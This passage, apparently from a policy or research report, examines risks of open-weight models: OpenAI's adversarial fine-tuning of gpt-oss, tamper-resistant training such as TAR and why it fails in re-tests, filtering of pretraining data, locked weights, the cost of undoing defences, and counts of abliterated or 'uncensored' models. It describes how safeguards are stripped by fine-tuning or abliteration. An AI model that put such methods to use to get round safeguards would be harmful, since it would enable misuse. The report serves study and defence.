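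The missing documents may be the most important limitation for adding abilities, because reinforcement learning provides only about one bit of information per answer and so teaches facts much more slowly than ordinary training on text.

OpenAI has some evidence that more biology text would not bring quick gains. Its o4-mini model is about as capable as gpt-oss in general and had about twice as much biology-related pretraining data, but the two did about equally well on biology once neither refused to answer. This compares only two models, so well-chosen documents might still help more.

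The reviewers also suggested that in every test the model make several attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this and expected little from extending it to every test. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, on the criteria for High. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

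The study also left out attackers with more resources than the hypothetical one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, people without that skill can download it. Only one party has to pay for a million-dollar run before others can use the retrained model.

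Tse and colleagues say that simulated attacks give "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could get out of a model. This overstates what these attacks show, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds.

### Test questions and real tasks

Most of the biology tests use harmless questions about steps where people tend to get stuck. A high score doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work with the model's help, and the researchers did not test novices. The tests could also miss abilities that no question covers. OpenAI notes that gpt-oss is limited in practical use because it handles only text and can't examine a photograph of a failed experiment.

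The reviewers also recommended that OpenAI measure how well attackers would do with two models, using a closed one for most of the work and an open-weight one for whatever the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless test questions, so the measurement would reveal little about malicious tasks. The reply is reasonable, but it also shows how much the tests differ from the misuse they are meant to predict.

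In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3, but the gap could be due to random variation because some confidence intervals were several points wide. The model card calls the two models' performance comparable.

### How quickly the comparison ages

The comparison with other open-weight models changed while OpenAI was running the study. At first, the main competitor was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with gpt-oss. Their release made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to what attackers could already download than it would have a few weeks earlier.

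The rival models' scores probably understate their worst case, because OpenAI neither retrained them nor gave them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues argue that this makes their comparison cautious, because a rival that matches the retrained gpt-oss without retraining is probably the more capable model. Because OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss, the study can't show how much the same training would add to a larger model such as Kimi K2.

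The cybersecurity result may become outdated first. Training gpt-oss on hacking challenges added little because the model was generally bad at managing long tasks. A newer model that handles long tasks well might gain much more from the same training, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment for each new model. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, training methods, design or tools change significantly.

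Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, each one can look acceptable even as the series reaches the High level. They expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Which developers publish such tests

In a March 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release, though others may have been published since. They worry that without common tests, developers will overlook dangerous abilities or add safeguards that only look good in evaluations.

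Tse and colleagues wrote their framework later that year. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. They call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release", citing OpenAI's study as their example. Under their framework, a developer may release weights without restrictions only if the risk from maliciously retrained versions is also broadly acceptable. That risk is hard to judge without making such a version.

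Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of concerns about misuse. It first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework's account of the release does not say whether those evaluations included retraining the model.

The same question arises for biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. A model that only completes or scores sequences has no refusals to remove. If its developer left certain virus data out of training and someone later retrained it on such data, any improvement would come from learning rather than from revealing an answer the model already had. The retraining might still need relatively little data, because the model would already have learned a lot about related sequences.

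*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of these risks, recommends that tests before release measure performance after adversarial fine-tuning. It also describes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a developer prove a model's score on a test without revealing the model's weights. But each proof applies only to one fixed model, so it would not cover a version that someone else retrains later.

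## Experiments on weights and hardware built to resist retraining

A developer that expects strangers to retrain its model can try to make this harder before release. It can train the weights so that they are harder to change with later training, or keep dangerous material out of pretraining so that there is less dangerous knowledge for retraining to recover. It can also release the model in a form that people can run but can't read or alter.

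### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary safety training stops once the model behaves well. It does nothing to make that behaviour hard to undo, so retraining on ten harmful examples can be enough to remove it. Tamper-resistant training adds a simulated attack. At each step, the program copies the model, retrains the copy as an attacker would, and checks how the copy behaves. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less.

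Peter Henderson and colleagues applied this idea to BERT-type language models in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They tried to make the attacker's loss after the attack as high as possible, according to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024).

A network with a single weight can show the mechanism. Suppose the weight is 2, the input is 1 and the attacker wants an output of 5. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step of the attack moves the weight to 2.6, where the squared error is 5.76 and its slope is −4.8. The defender wants a larger error after the attack, so uses that slope to push the original weight the other way, from 2 to 1.52. The same attack now reaches only 2.2 and leaves an error of 7.75. However, a second step takes the weight to almost 2.8, past the earlier 2.6, so the defence has delayed the attacker by less than one step. A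 real network has billions of weights, and defenders hope to find settings that work well on harmless text but from which an attacker's training makes little progress.

Tamirisa and colleagues extended the method to larger language models that write text. Their version, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), looks for the weights θ that minimise this sum:

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

The inner level is attack(θ), the weights after several steps of simulated fine-tuning. L₁ is low when the attacked copy still does badly on the dangerous subject, and E averages it over attacks that the program picks at random. L₂ protects the model's usefulness, and is low when the original model predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were before. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. Without L₂, the program could succeed by filling the model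 with noise, which would resist tampering but make the model useless.

The choice of L₁ turned out to matter a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's loss, as Henderson's group had, the loss shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then soon fell again. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

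H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so a copy with high entropy picks tokens almost at random. With this goal, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in its run.

TAR only makes an existing safeguard harder to remove, so the model must already have one. The safeguard used to restrict knowledge about weapons is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to lose something it has learned. This training pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random values and leaves its activations on other text unchanged.

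Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that test weapons-related knowledge without being hazardous themselves. TAR resisted tampering far better than 12 other defences at a similar level of general ability, and held for hundreds of training steps. They limited the attacker's compute, such as to 500 steps, and did not test attacks that use only prompts.

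### What happened when other people ran the tests

TAR's developers also claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked that claim and one about RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text into noise, and its developers had reported that a defended Llama 2 still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

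For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the original code, data, settings and defended model. They changed only one thing, allowing ordinary random variation between runs, and repeated each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, so the original report was accurate. But in two settings, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as a retrained Llama 2 with no defence. Random variation alone also made TAR fail, even though Qi and colleagues used the latest version of the defended model, as its developers had requested.

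An attacker can exploit variation between runs. If an attempt to remove a safeguard fails, the attacker still has the original file and can start again, so a defence's worst result across several runs is a fairer measure than its average. A defence that holds in four runs out of five delays the attacker by a few attempts.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found the same instability in RepNoise. After one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores in three runs were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while those of a newer defence, BECON, were 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. RepNoise looked clearly better in the first run, the only one used in the paper's main comparison, but was clearly worse in the other two. BECON's consistency is encouraging, but it doesn't show that BECON would hold against a different kind of attack.

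Other small changes, such as running the same fine-tuning with a different program or altering the format of the test questions, also made the two defences look much weaker. Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should make narrow claims about what a defence can withstand, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe should withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

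In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues write that papers introducing defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when others attack them. Defences that last longer usually remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Unlearning has a similar record. According to Tse and colleagues, it tends to obscure dangerous knowledge without removing it, and retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods. Examples unrelated to the knowledge couldn't restore it if it were gone.

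### Defended models that lost their general ability

Hossain and colleagues tested defences more broadly in *TamperBench*, their comparison of tampering methods. They used five versions of the Llama 3 assistant with 8 billion weights, each published by its developers with a different defence. Without a defence, this model averaged 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 after malicious tampering.

One of the five defences, CRL, trains the model to separate its activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. It reduced the damage from harmless retraining, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference to the average after malicious tampering. TAR lowered the score for the most damaging attack from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model got only about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Answers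 in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

*TamperBench* measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, but TAR's developers had mainly tried to block knowledge about weapons, so the benchmark doesn't quite test what TAR was for. They reported that it was only marginally effective at protecting refusals. Even so, losing more than half of a model's score on general questions is a serious drawback for any safeguard.

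Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models each, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, but average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Four others had almost no effect on harmfulness in the two assistant models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in the Llama assistant but did not reduce it in the other two models.

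The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings for two of the defences. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama 3 both scored 0.56 after the weak attack. With the new settings, a defence called Booster lowered this to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for Llama 3. TAR lowered the Llama assistant's score from 0.39 to 0.22. After a full-strength attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers might still find such a defence useful, because a few harmful examples could slip into a large collection of harmless ones.

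### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training both start with a model already trained on dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the model from learning it. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

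The filter had two stages, because checking every document with a language model would have taken a lot of computing. A simple program first searched for words from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these words and were kept without further checks. A small language model, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, then classified the rest to determine which to remove. The filtering used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed words, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

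O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with the four-option biology questions from WMDP. Scores on these questions can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also built a harder version that doesn't show the model the options. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on other subjects did not fall.

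The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed topics. The paper reports that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that redirects a model's activations on dangerous text.

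Filtering probably lasts longer because retraining then has to teach the model a subject missing from its training data, which takes many examples and many steps. Restoring a suppressed fact takes only a small change to the weights. The scarcity of suitable text may hinder retraining as much as the number of steps does.

The results warrant some caution because the models were small, could not hold a conversation and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues also ran both the defence and the attacks. They tuned the attacks to be as strong as they could, but expect other attacks to extract more.

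### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model can use a fact it lacks if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Anyone who runs a model locally can give it a textbook or connect it to a search engine, so filtering protects least where the dangerous information is easy to find.

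It is unclear how much this matters. If a search engine can find the answer, so can a person, and the model may add little. But experts are better than beginners at searching for technical information and judging what they find. The same may be true of language models, so a filtered model could be a worse research assistant even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

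Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied abstracts, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining it with filtering. The combination also did better against some other attacks. Every defence they tried, including the combination, failed when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, using documents that another language model had rewritten. This barely slowed an attacker and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false documents on the subject helped the models guess better.

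### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of ineffective filtering. The evidence is OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology text but did no better.

Several factors could explain why this result looks so different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues removed anything that looked related to a fairly broad subject and accepted the loss of many harmless documents. OpenAI has not published how much it removed, and a commercial developer has a strong reason to keep useful biology. If filtering halves the text on a subject, a large model may still learn most of what it needs from the rest. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter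 filters. The tests also differed because OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss could use a web browser, which would supply some of the missing facts.

Neither study settles how well filtering works on a large model. A direct test would run the same attack on two versions of a large model, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Pretraining a second model of that size only for the comparison would be very expensive.

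How well filtering pretraining data works depends on the subject being filtered as well as the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The steps of a laboratory procedure appear in few documents, and a model can't easily work them out from the rest of its training data. A model needs no such precise information to be rude or willing to help with a crime. Ten examples are enough to teach it to comply, so removing examples of compliance from pretraining can't achieve much. In two other studies, models pretrained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. Both research teams suspect that a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it.

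Cybersecurity is difficult for a different reason. Finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding it to break in, so a developer could hardly filter the harmful knowledge out of the training data without losing the useful knowledge. Both tasks also depend on programming skill, and few customers would want a model trained without code.

In July 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog described a newer method meant to preserve useful knowledge by collecting chosen abilities in separate modules during pretraining. The developer can keep the full model for trusted customers and leave a module out of the version it releases. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale so far.

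### Weights that the user can't read

Retraining requires weights that a program can read and change. A developer can block that access and still let people run all or part of the model on their own machines.

With hardware locking, the model runs only on approved machines. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a secure processor decrypts them in a protected part of the chip after checking that the machine and its software are approved. As long as the lock holds, the owner can't copy the weights, strip out a filter or start a training run. The clinic could use such a machine and keep its patient records in the building, but it would need the developer's permission to retrain the model on its letters.

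The main drawback is that every user needs special hardware, and somebody has to certify each new type of machine even though both models and hardware change quickly. Casper and colleagues think this could be prohibitive for developers with little money. As with models inside phones, the lock also has to stay secure on every machine.

In a split deployment, some of the model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest run on the developer's server. If the developer keeps the last layers, the user can't generate text without the server. The user also can't retrain the local layers, because that requires gradients from the later layers. The developer can monitor for misuse and withdraw the model by shutting down the server.

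This makes the user wait longer, because each token requires a round trip to the server. If each trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 300-token letter takes an extra 15 seconds. The clinic would also send the server activations computed from its patients' notes, and researchers are still studying how much of the original text someone could reconstruct from them.

The hidden layers aren't necessarily safe either. A user who sees their inputs and outputs can train a substitute that behaves the same way. Casper and colleagues say this is easy when the hidden part is small, but nobody yet knows how the difficulty grows with the model's size and the share of it that stays hidden. Keeping more layers on the server is presumably safer, but makes the arrangement more like an ordinary hosted model.

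Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. In a simple version for addition, a developer hides a 3 by adding 40 and a 5 by adding 25. Someone who sees only 43 and 30 can add them to get 73, and the developer then subtracts 65 to get the right answer, 8. Real schemes are far more secure and can also multiply, which a neural network needs. A developer could publish a model in encrypted form and keep for itself the ability to encrypt requests for it. People could then hold all the weights without being able to read them, retrain them or use them without the developer's help.

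However, each operation on encrypted numbers takes much more computation than the same operation on unencrypted ones. Casper and colleagues say that existing software is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. Even the larger version of BERT from 2018, with 340 million weights, is too big, and the clinic's model has 8 billion.

| Method | What the user holds | What it prevents | Main drawbacks |
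|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware locking | Encrypted weights for an approved machine | Copying, and retraining without permission, while the lock holds | Special hardware for every user |
| Split deployment | Some of the layers | Running or retraining the full model without the server | A delay for every token; users can reconstruct small hidden parts |
| Homomorphic encryption | All the weights in encrypted form | Reading or retraining the weights, or using them without the developer | Too slow for models beyond tens of millions of weights |

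A model that people receive in any of these ways is not open-weight in the usual sense, because they can't run all of it independently. They also can't study its weights or adapt it to a language or task the developer has ignored. Casper and colleagues therefore treat these methods as possible stages on the way to a full release, during which a developer can watch how people use a model before giving up control. They expect hardware locking and homomorphic encryption to be useful only in niche cases. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet demonstrated a frontier model with encrypted weights or keys held inside graphics processors.

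### What it costs to outlast a defence

Defences for weights that people can read are usually rated by how many attack steps they survive, which is easy to convert into a cost. In *Deep Ignorance*, each step of the attack covered about 33,000 tokens. A LoRA step of that size on the clinic's 8-billion-weight model takes 4 × 8 billion × 33,000, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A gaming card running at 50 trillion FLOP per second finishes it in 21 seconds, which costs less than half a cent at the rental price of $0.78 an hour.

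| Steps the defence survives | Training text | Time on one card | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 million tokens | under 2 hours | $1.40 |
| 10,000 | 330 million tokens | 58 hours | $45 |
| 1 million | 33 billion tokens | 8 months | $4,500 |
| 220 million | 7.2 trillion tokens | 146 years | $1 million |

By this estimate, undoing a defence that lasts 300 steps takes about as much computing as teaching the clinic's model to write letters. Undoing one that lasts more than thirty times as long would cost $45. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Their estimate of minutes is right for short examples. Two thousand steps, each on eight examples of 100 tokens, would take the gaming card 17 minutes. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used much more text and took about 17 hours on two professional cards.

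Larger models cost more to attack. Running 10,000 steps of the same size on the trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model from the earlier example would cost about $4,500 on sixteen rented gaming cards. That is too much for a casual experiment but well within the budget of a criminal group or a small company.

The last row of the table is close to a limit. Pretraining the clinic's model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $3 million by the same arithmetic, and someone who could afford that would not need to remove anybody's safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues leave such attackers out of their tests for this reason. No defence in readable weights can be permanent, because the holder can change every weight or, in the worst case, discard them all and start again. The strongest possible defence would therefore make the released model no more useful to an attacker than random weights,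 and the tested defences fall far short of that.

Computing is rarely the scarce input, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data may be. The text they used to attack their own models came from the makers of WMDP, who reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and test questions. That is over 4,000 times the $45 in the table, though it includes the cost of the questions. The text was also a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. Collecting text that teaches a model to do something dangerous would take rare expertise, and people with that expertise may not need the model. Little is known about how much a given dataset would achieve.

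A shortage of training data hinders retraining only when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Anyone can write ten examples of a model complying with harmful requests, so the need for data does little to protect refusals. Once somebody publishes a retrained model, others can also use it without the data or skill needed to make it.

Even so, a defence can be useful if it stops people who would give up after a failed attempt, or delays the others while hospitals, software companies and governments prepare. It can also prevent accidents, and the evidence for this use is strongest. CRL reduced the harm from benign retraining without a measurable loss of general ability, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked knowledge of biological threats after training on ordinary text. The clinic does not want to remove its model's safeguards, so it may only need a defence that survives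 a few hundred training steps on letters to patients.

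## Observation: retrained models in circulation

The clinic's retrained model would stay on a server in its own building, where nobody outside could count it. Researchers can count only the models that people publish, and most counts come from Hugging Face. The number of public model repositories there grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, about 2,500 a day, according to a report by the site that the Chinese news outlet Wallstreetcn (2026) summarises. (A repository is a folder that usually holds one model, sometimes in several formats.) Hugging Face (2026) also says that its users increasingly publish derived models, such as fine-tuned versions and adapters, instead of only downloading other people's.

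### How researchers count derived models

People who upload a model can name its parent in machine-readable form and state whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge, which combines the weights of several models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these declarations to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One tree starts with an IBM Granite language model, which has 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned and the other 13 were only quantised, which involves no retraining. The number of derived models is therefore a poor guide to how many people have retrained a model.

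The declarations are voluntary, and a model whose uploader names no parent looks like an original. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models had no description page, and that descriptions tend to get shorter from one generation to the next. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the original developer's terms. Other studies use the same public records, so they have the same gaps. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses the records to show which models people fine-tune, and *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models.

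People adapt Alibaba's Qwen models most, by Hugging Face's count. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 figures of 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). Different definitions of a derivative could explain much of the gap. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* reports that in March 2026 Hugging Face counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base, but over 200,000 repositories tagged with its name.

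FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most children of any model in the data from Laufer and colleagues.

Most published models are rarely used. Wallstreetcn reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* therefore counts a derived model only if it has more than five downloads. Even with this filter, derived models are concentrated in five families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google's models. Long chains of retraining are less common, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original.

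Download counts are a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one person, or an automated test that fetches the model every night, can add many downloads. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one.

### Two uses with measured results

The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) describes two examples, given by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, of what people have built on open models. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseases of cassava, a staple root crop, with a model that runs on a phone in fields without a signal. A Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand trains speech models under a licence that keeps the data in the community.

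In *Deep Learning for Image-Based Cassava Disease Detection* (2017), Ramcharan and colleagues took an image network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained it on 2,756 photographs from Tanzania. Their best version classified 93% of new photographs correctly. The task is harder in a field. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model* (2020), Mrisho and colleagues tested a phone app for two viral diseases of cassava, which was right 65% of the time. The app was still useful, because agricultural advisers scored 40 to 58% and farmers 18 to 31%.

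NVIDIA reports that the Māori models transcribe Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%. These are a vendor's figures, since NVIDIA supplied the software and hardware. Both projects show why people want weights they can retrain. Few developers would build a product for a small language or a disease that affects one crop, and these users needed a model that worked offline or kept their data local.

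### Counting models without safeguards

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, made the first large count of models that people had modified to refuse less. A program searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, then excluded models that don't generate text. In September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, or about 0.4% of the site.

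The search terms included "uncensored" and "jailbreak" but also "roleplay", which might describe a model that only plays characters in a game. The count may therefore include models with intact safeguards, and it misses any model whose uploader used none of the terms. To check what such labels mean, Sokhansanj sent unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 18.8%, so the label usually indicated weaker safeguards, though the modified models still refused some requests.

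New repositories appeared fastest in the second half of 2024, and growth had slowed by the time of the count. About half were based on Llama models. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, the same as the clinic's model, and 53.5% of the repositories contained files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF lets a program keep part of a model in main memory when the graphics card doesn't have enough memory for all of it.

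GGUF repositories were much less prominent in downloads, accounting for about 2.8 million of the 43.1 million that Sokhansanj could trace. All quantised models together accounted for only about a tenth. Much of the activity was repackaging. One account held 18.5% of the repositories and seems to belong to a person who converts other people's models into convenient formats. A single edited model can therefore appear in the count several times.

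Later counts used other definitions. An NPR report from May 2026, carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, counted over 6,000 models that people had edited by one method, abliteration, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on three tags. The highest figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, and appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

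| Source | Date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models matching any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models edited by abliteration | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | over 6,500 |
| CBS News | Late September 2026 | Repositories advertising a model as uncensored or without safeguards | over 29,000 |

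The table's figures fall by a quarter and then more than quadruple in about two months, more likely because the definitions changed than because the number of models did. Only NPR compares the same category at two dates, and part of the tenfold rise it reports probably comes from people switching methods. NPR cites researchers at a US counterterrorism centre who say that abliterated models now outnumber those that lost their safeguards in other ways. The highest count is only about 1% of the repositories on Hugging Face.

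### Editing without training

Abliteration reduces a model's refusals without retraining it. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings largely determines whether it refuses. Abliteration finds the corresponding pattern in the weights and cancels it, without using gradient descent or examples of harmful answers. A count of abliterated models is therefore evidence of what people do with readable weights, but not of how often they fine-tune them.

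Software has made the method easy to use. Reporters for the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware (their article also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The developer of the program they used told them that people had made more than 3,500 models with it, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his claims, and the second has the same problems as any other download count.

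Edited versions also appear soon after each release. Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular open-weight models were online in less than three days, and in less than a day for one Alibaba model.

### What the main platform removes

Hugging Face can decide what to host, but it can't access copies on private disks. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is harder to apply to models that will do these things if asked but have no stated purpose.

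Stokel-Walker found that enforcement was uneven even when uploaders openly stated a model's purpose. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. In November the same uploader still offered other models without safeguards, and other accounts still advertised models for attacks. One of those accounts claimed to have tested its model by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

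Hugging Face does not want to ban every model that has lost its refusals. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", since refusals can also block legitimate work, as happened when the company was investigating a break-in on its own servers. He said the company regularly acts against content that breaks its rules. In Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, Irene Solaiman, who leads its public policy work, calls the platform "necessarily permissive" towards contributors. Open platforms could let only verified members publish models, but she worries about open source becoming closed.

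Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone is different. Removing a model from the main platform would mostly affect people who lack the skill or patience to make their own. It may also move the files elsewhere. After pressure from payment processors led another model-sharing site to ban image models of real people, users uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still there more than a week after that report.

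### Sexual images of real people

The clearest evidence of harm from retrained models concerns images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025), a University of Oxford study, reports that two model-sharing sites offered almost 35,000 adapters that make an image generator produce pictures of a particular person. These adapters had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of them depicted women, ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of their descriptions indicated a sexual purpose.

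Most of these models use LoRA, the same method as the clinic's adapter. Hawkins and colleagues say that making one can take as few as 20 pictures of the person, 24 GB of graphics memory and 15 minutes. An RTX 4090 gaming card has that much memory, and many people have 20 public photographs of themselves online.

The download counts don't measure how many images people made or shared. But an adapter for making sexual images of someone without their consent targets that person, unlike a general text model without refusals.

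Data on actual requests are available for Hugging Face's "Spaces", demonstrations that run on the company's own servers and that anyone can use in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, reports that Spaces have almost no safeguards against sexual images of people who have not consented. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, the group found that seven of nine leading image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation.

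According to MLex (2026), nearly three quarters of requests in the largest Hugging Face Spaces were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 60% of all requests there, sought to sexualise a person. These figures cover a few popular tools, not image models in general. Hugging Face hosts these tools, so it could filter the requests whether or not anyone has retrained the underlying models.

### Images of child sexual abuse

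Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The main evidence on the images comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed.

In October 2023, the IWF reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. IWF analysts examined the 11,108 images most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under British law. In a July 2024 follow-up, they reported finding over 3,500 more criminal images on the same forum. The IWF also reported that offenders were using fine-tuned models to create new images of real children who had already been abused.

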